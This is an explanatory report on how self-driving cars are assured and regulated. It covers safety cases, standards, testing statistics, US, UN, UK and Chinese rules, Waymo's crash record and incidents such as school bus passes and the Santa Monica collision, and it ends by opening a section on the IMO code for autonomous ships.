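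The claim itself may be incomplete. Children also cross the road to reach school buses, often far from any school, so a car could satisfy every row and still drive past a stopped bus. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Better evidence for the four sub-claims would not reveal such a gap. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers developers ready-made patterns for safety cases, which may help them avoid omitting a whole branch of the argument.

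Wagner and Carlan point out that the premises of a safety case may stop being true, because self-driving cars work in complex and unpredictable surroundings. For example, a school may open a new entrance, or children may start riding a new kind of scooter. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that manufacturers need a convincing argument both before and after release, and that it will face scrutiny again in liability cases.

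In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). One collision does not refute a claim that allows for some remaining risk, but a company with the safety case above would have to find out whether a sub-claim had failed and whether it had underestimated the risk.

### What the standards add

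Several published standards tell developers what to examine. Each deals with a different way in which the car could fail to yield.

| Standard | Subject | Example near a school |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A camera loses power as a child steps out |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Low sun hides a child from a working camera |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | Nobody has made a claim about school buses |
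| ISO/PAS 8800 | Parts of the vehicle that use AI | The training data contains too few children |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. A higher rating requires stricter engineering. A driverless car has nobody aboard who can be relied on to steer away, so the last factor cannot lower the rating.

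ISO 21448 covers cases in which nothing in the car has broken, as when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a newer standard for automated driving, to fill the gap. UL 4600 lists subjects that the safety argument has to address, but sets no pass mark for the car's driving.

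The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers how developers specify, train and check AI components. Regulators are still working out what else AI requires. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for their data, models and updates, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The proposal would not require separate AI tests for each product.

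Japan raised a harder problem in the same month. Some new cars use an *end-to-end* system, a single AI model that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Japan's paper notes that investigators may be unable to see how such a model reached a decision, or to reproduce that decision. In the school example, the company could not test detection and prediction separately, so it would need a different argument, based more on how the whole car behaves.

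### Scenarios, simulators and test tracks

A *scenario* is a traffic situation with numbers that a tester can vary. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, for example, the tester can change the car's speed, the distance to the van, the child's height and walking speed, the light and the wetness of the road. Ten values for each of these six quantities give a million combinations. At 50 track tests a day, a team would need about 55 years to try them all.

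A simulator can run test scenarios far faster, and developers can search for the combinations of conditions that end badly, as Müller and colleagues did with ships. But a simulated child walks only as programmed, and simulated cameras may not reproduce glare or a dirty lens. Developers can check a simulator by repeating some scenarios on a track. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of the child and the real car stops 50 centimetres short of a dummy, some near misses in the simulator may be collisions on the road.

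Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, but testers can do only a small number of runs. If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be 14%, because a car that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Manufacturers can also tune a car to a test they know in advance, and a dummy on rails does not hesitate or turn back as a child might.

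Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), authorities that approve fully automated cars combine tests with a review of the manufacturer's documents and safety management. In 2025 the European Commission published guidance on the tests these authorities should run themselves.

A weakness of all three methods is that somebody has to think of the scenario. For example, a list based on Uber's design would probably have left out people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

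### What staged release can find

Self-driving cars encounter situations on public roads that nobody thought of, and releasing the cars in stages limits how many people those situations endanger. A company usually begins with a safety driver at the wheel, then removes the driver in a small area, and later allows the cars to drive on more streets, at more hours and in more kinds of weather.

California requires these stages by law. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. A car must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and a heavy truck 500,000. The law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists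 a lower requirement of 10,000 miles per phase for slow vehicles.

Miles driven with a safety driver are hard to interpret. Whenever the driver takes over, the developer has to work out, usually in simulation, what the car would have done next. The driver may also fail to take over, as in Tempe. The total mileage gives little information about which situations the cars met. If a company drove its 50,000 miles during the summer holidays, for example, its cars would rarely encounter children leaving school.

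A small first stage also finds mostly common problems. If a dangerous situation arises on average once every million miles, a company that drives 50,000 miles has about a 5% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would then encounter it about every ten days. Passengers and bystanders would be the first people exposed to the problem, and the bystanders have not agreed to take part.

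### How many miles would it take?

It seems natural to let the cars drive until the record proves them safe. The difficulty is that deaths are rare per mile, even with human drivers. If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is approximately

e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n death-free miles, set this chance to 5%. Then rn = 3, so

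r = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet happened. For the 20 track tests, that limit is 3/20, or 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is lower, a company would need

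3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years.

A car could also fail this test and still be safe. If it were exactly as dangerous as the average American driver, it would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If it were twice as safe, the chance would be 22%, and if ten times as safe, 74%. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Measuring a car's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

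Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Fleets have grown since then. *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* (Ibrahim, 2026) cites a Waymo analysis of more than 271 million driverless miles. But Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying the public, so a new company still cannot use this method before releasing its cars.

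The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out this assumption while agreeing with the RAND researchers' conclusion. But developers often update their software and move into new cities. Counting only the miles driven with the current version would reset the total to zero with each update, while counting every old mile would overstate the evidence for safety, because an update can introduce a new fault. Developers therefore also have to justify in the safety case how much weight they give the old miles.

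The number of miles needed also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. The 1.09 figure includes drunk drivers and old cars. If a careful driver in a modern car had half that death rate, a company would need 550 million death-free miles to show that its cars were safer than that driver.

Developers can learn faster from events that happen more often. Studying an event 100 times as common as a death takes only 2.75 million miles of driving. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on near misses to the UN group that writes the rules for self-driving cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A ranking based on distance to the vehicle ahead rated a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

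Those recordings show people driving, and software may have different kinds of accidents. A car that brakes hard for a child records a near miss, but a car that never detects the child and passes half a metre away may record nothing unusual. Near-miss records therefore need to be checked against the raw recordings, as do estimates of rare encounters.

### Who decides in the United States

No US federal agency approves a self-driving car's driving before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps but set no requirements for how the software drives. If a defect appears later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and require a recall.

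A car with no pedals or mirrors breaks rules written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted Amazon's Zoox the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption covers parts of eight standards and lets NHTSA control the service through operational authorisations. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

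The exemption gives NHTSA some control before release, but only because the vehicle's design is unusual. A company that puts the same software in an ordinary car needs no exemption. In September, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis, which Tesla had deployed without going through the exemption process, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026).

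NHTSA has also begun work on rules for how self-driving vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them before President Trump's term ends. It is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for such standards and is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027. In June 2026 it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.

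In May 2026 a US House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require makers of driverless trucks to show, in a documented safety case, that the trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, note that the committee responsible for cars had not agreed by mid-June on a similar bill, the SELF DRIVE Act.

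For now, the states decide who may operate. California's rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, are among the strictest. Applicants must submit a description of their safety case, which the DMV reviews, possibly with outside experts. It can limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or weather, and local emergency officials can order cars to leave an area within two minutes. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, as the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. At least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

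### The United Nations rules, Britain and China

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving. They come in two legal forms with matching technical requirements.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

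The other form, a global technical regulation, is made under an agreement that includes the United States and China. Both voted for it, along with the EU, the UK and eight other parties, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Each country then decides whether to put it into its own law. Sidley expects that the United States almost certainly will not.

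Manufacturers under these rules must have an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test methods and a data recorder, and must report problems after release. The rules require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but set no numerical threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification that would let manufacturers choose how to make this comparison, as long as they explain their method, so two companies could use different methods.

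The drafters also debated whether the definition of other road users should include animals, as proposed by an expert from Sentient Futures, which campaigns on animals and AI. Others answered that the rules already list animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The group adopted its text without the change and agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

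According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper in October found that some requirements in the new regulation had no matching assessment method. The FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology. The UN group has three more years to develop the rules.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to start a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services in spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN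 rules to help make deployment possible in the UK.

China approves automated cars through pilot programmes. In November 2023, four ministries set up a national scheme in which a manufacturer and an operator apply together to use a vehicle in a limited area. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars for certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Level 3 cars drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Cities also issue their own permits for robotaxis. At the UN vote, China's representative said the country was willing to implement the global rules.

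### Should somebody outside the company judge the argument?

Some developers publish parts of their reasoning about safety. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, released the structure of its safety case in 2021, and Waymo described its own approach in 2023. These documents show outsiders which subjects a company has considered, but they seldom contain enough data to check a particular claim, such as how often the car fails to detect a child at dusk.

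Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, wants independent checks on these arguments. He also warns that a good average can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while self-driving cars kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. A company could truthfully report that total deaths fell by 30% without mentioning that pedestrian deaths rose by half.

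Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, has proposed adapting the licensing exams that people take for self-driving cars. An examiner would test the car's abilities, regardless of the company's own test results.

The SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to write safety cases, but people outside the company might never read them. At a hearing in January 2026, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the bill did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. Regulators might therefore first read a safety case after an accident.

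Developers have reasonable objections to outside approval. They know their systems best, the software changes faster than a regulator can review it, and delay does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers. Ibrahim makes this last argument about Washington, D.C., where a council committee rejected a bill to allow driverless taxis. Ibrahim thinks allowing them could have prevented thousands of accidents.

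Morrison's planned tests would avoid some of the dispute, since a manufacturer could know for certain whether its car had passed. They also fit US law better, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. But as with any list of scenarios, a car could pass every test and still meet a situation the list doesn't cover.

An independent reviewer could not tell from 50,000 test miles whether a car kills people less often than human drivers do. Finding a missing claim is much easier. A school district asked to comment on the fragment above would probably mention buses at once, and a rowing club could have told the test team in Baltimore where its members row. Checking the miss rate for children is harder, because the reviewer needs the raw recordings as well as the company's summary.

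## What does the record of deployed self-driving cars show?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service. Its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver in the same cities. They have also repeatedly made certain mistakes that barely affect the crash rates, such as driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

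### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They had about 183 crashes that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, so its cars had 82% fewer. They had 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

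Three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, as with the three boat collisions, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be from 85% to 99%. The figures count deaths and serious injuries together. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, a record with no deaths is compatible with an average of up to about three, so even that record would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars kill less often.

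The next table breaks down the injury crashes. The intervals reflect chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human figure.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
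| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Rear-end crashes fell least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several operators. In these crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind.

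The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Waymo's cars usually collide with other people's cars, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

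Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also weights that rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56.

Raw crash totals are misleading because operators must report even slight contact. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Totals also rise as the fleet grows. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, while the company's crash rate per million miles fell.

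### How much do the objections change the result?

Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, so independent findings are more persuasive, even though its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and outsiders can download the data. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They counted any crash that a person would typically report to the police, so minor crashes weigh more heavily than in Waymo's figures. This probably explains much of the difference between the results. An early peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo, covering 7.1 million miles, also found a smaller reduction in police-reported crashes (55%) than in injury crashes (80%).

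Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. There is still no comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

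Empty cars also make Waymo's injury rate look better, because they have no passenger to hurt. About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, 14% of those with an empty car injured somebody, compared with 44% of those with a passenger and 66% of crashes with a human driver. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as those with passengers, the driverless injury rate would have been about 1.6 times as high.

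Applying these objections to Waymo's published rates gives a rough idea of how much they matter.

| Assumption | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Every Waymo has a passenger | 3.77 | 1.05 | 72% |
| Both of these | 2.56 | 1.05 | 59% |
| Both, against a driver with half the average rate | 1.28 | 1.05 | 18% |

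Because people do leave injury crashes unreported, dropping the correction for them is too harsh. Even without it, Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver, though it is less certain that they are much safer than a careful one. The objection about empty cars hardly affects the pedestrian figures, because the injured person is outside the car. Without the correction, the reduction in pedestrian injuries would be 89%.

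The comparison leaves out freeways, where California barred Waymo from driving in November 2026. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Honda that tried to drive around a Waymo while entering a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, the comparison would leave out a crash like this. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched, but a car that stops in unexpected places may cause more such crashes than a human driver does.

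Waymo's crash rates include every crash, regardless of fault. Understanding AI's earlier review, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, examined 45 major crashes and attributed most to human error. The clearest exception was a mechanical failure in which a front wheel came off a Waymo in Austin. Both of the newsletter's reviews relied heavily on the operator's own descriptions, which may favour the operator. Jang had a language model read such descriptions to determine which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these.

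### Other operators

American operators have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but few publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types across all operators. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56% as large. These figures don't measure whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers, and they mostly reflect Waymo, which accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes.

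The record for other companies consists mostly of incidents. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a partner of Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In April 2026, a malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox both claim their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times, but outsiders need mileage data as well as crash reports to check this.

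### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers travelling in either direction usually have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Atlanta's schools recorded six Waymos driving past such buses between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In one of these cases, on 22 September, a Waymo came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

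Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. The company's cars have features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what others will do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. In effect, the software ranked not blocking a bus above not passing it, and the correction reversed that order. This explanation probably doesn't cover the earliest Atlanta case, which came months before the release.

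Waymo installed the software fix between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district told NHTSA five incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

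The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so and whether it would file a recall. Waymo declined to suspend the service, but filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

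NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how an empty Waymo passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed it.

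The car stopped correctly for the school bus, then passed it after a human agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet given a cause or explained what the agent could see. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unusual, but the agent was there as a safeguard. A stricter design could keep the car stopped until its own cameras showed that the stop arms were in, regardless of the agent's answer. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, perhaps behind a broken-down bus, and delay the traffic behind it.

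*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, Waymo cars had improperly passed school buses 23 times in Austin and nine times in Atlanta. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. It also said that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

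Waymo had two dozen violations in about half a school year, compared with 5,000 by human drivers, a ratio of roughly one to 200. Waymo did better than human drivers only if its cars made up more than one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If human violations have since fallen, as Waymo says the district has reported, its share would have to be higher still. Waymo's share may well be high enough, but the public figures aren't sufficient to tell.

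On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

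Both statements can be true. The violations after the correction may all date from the winter, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. The months since March also include the summer holidays. A majority after the correction does not mean that violations became more frequent, since the period after it was longer and the fleet was growing. But if the correction had fully worked, there would have been no violations after it. The total is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. A recall query is only the start of an inquiry.

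### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of that car. The empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and had minor injuries.

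Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A crash at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the difference matters for how badly a child is hurt. The NTSB has not yet published its own estimate of the impact speed.

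The claim is plausible. If both brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the software reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner than the person would explain the gap between 6 and 14 mph. But the model assumes that the human driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) instead examines whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around.

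The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so the car was well within it, but about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier the limit had been 15 mph. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount for every metre it travels. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking from 15 mph needs a fall of only 15² = 225 to stop. If the girl had run out at the same distance in front of a Waymo doing 15 mph, it would therefore have stopped before reaching her. An attentive human driver approaching at about 12 mph would also have stopped.

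Waymo's figure is thus reasonable evidence of how well the car reacted, but it doesn't settle NHTSA's question. Human drivers might not have gone slower. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, notes that many people exceed the limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. The Waymo may have done better than the typical driver on that street but worse than a driver who saw the children and slowed to walking pace.

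### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Nobody was hurt, but the car could have been carrying passengers.

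The car detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly, so better sensors would not have prevented this. The recall Waymo filed in May covered 3,791 vehicles running its fifth- or sixth-generation system. As a stopgap, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. A permanent fix was still in development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Narrowing the domain is quick and needs no new driving skill, but it works only where someone can predict the flood.

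Waymo's cars also drove into freeway roadworks. In April, six of them passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo finished installing a correction on 29 June.

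In November, three more Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the encounters on that freeway had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted its freeway service in other states. The danger was mainly to road workers, who rely on drivers to keep out of closed lanes.

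### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The best-known injury involving a robotaxi occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car responded as usual by pulling over. It dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres).

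Pulling over after a minor crash is sensible because a stopped car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. The software needed to check for this before moving the car. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars could not operate safely without a human driver, as Blad notes. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA is examining what the Waymo did before and after the impact.

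### How a good average can coexist with a repeated failure

An illegal school bus pass affects the crash rate only if it leads to a collision, and a few such collisions would hardly change the average. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At 200 million miles a year and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have about 134 injury crashes a year, compared with 754 for human drivers over the same distance. If its cars also illegally passed 50 stopped school buses a year and hit a child in one pass out of 100, they would injure a child every two years on average, but the reduction in injury crashes would still be 82%.

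Common crashes, such as collisions at junctions, dominate the average, and Waymo's cars do very well at avoiding them. Most miles include no school bus, flood or closed lane. A fleet can therefore prevent hundreds of injuries at junctions while handling one rare type of encounter worse than human drivers do. This is one way for risk to shift between groups, as Koopman warns.

Cars that run the same software also share its faults. A human driver who misjudges a stopped bus does not make other drivers do the same, but Waymo's September release put that fault in a whole fleet. The seven cars that drove between cones all did so on a single day. One update can also correct every car within days, if it addresses the right cause.

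Counting violations per encounter with a stopped school bus shows a risk that a rate per mile hides. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks of term time. The cameras on the buses would also record violations that Waymo's software missed.

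## How are autonomous vessels certified and regulated?

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, the first international safety code for autonomous ships. The code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships far larger than the uncrewed craft in the three investigated collisions. Those small craft fall under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and any national rules that exist.

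### Which ships does the MASS Code cover?

The full text of the Code is annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. SOLAS counts any ship that is not a passenger ship as a cargo ship, so a survey vessel can qualify. But chapter I applies only to international voyages and excludes cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, and 500 corresponds to about 1,900 cubic metres. A 5-metre survey craft has a gross tonnage of about 1, so chapter I excludes it.

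The Code also excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, and ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. The NOAA craft on Lake Erie would therefore be excluded whatever its size. The Code does not cover passenger vessels either, including self-steering ferries. According to the shipping news site gCaptain (2026), IMO will consider extending the Code to passenger vessels as it gains experience.

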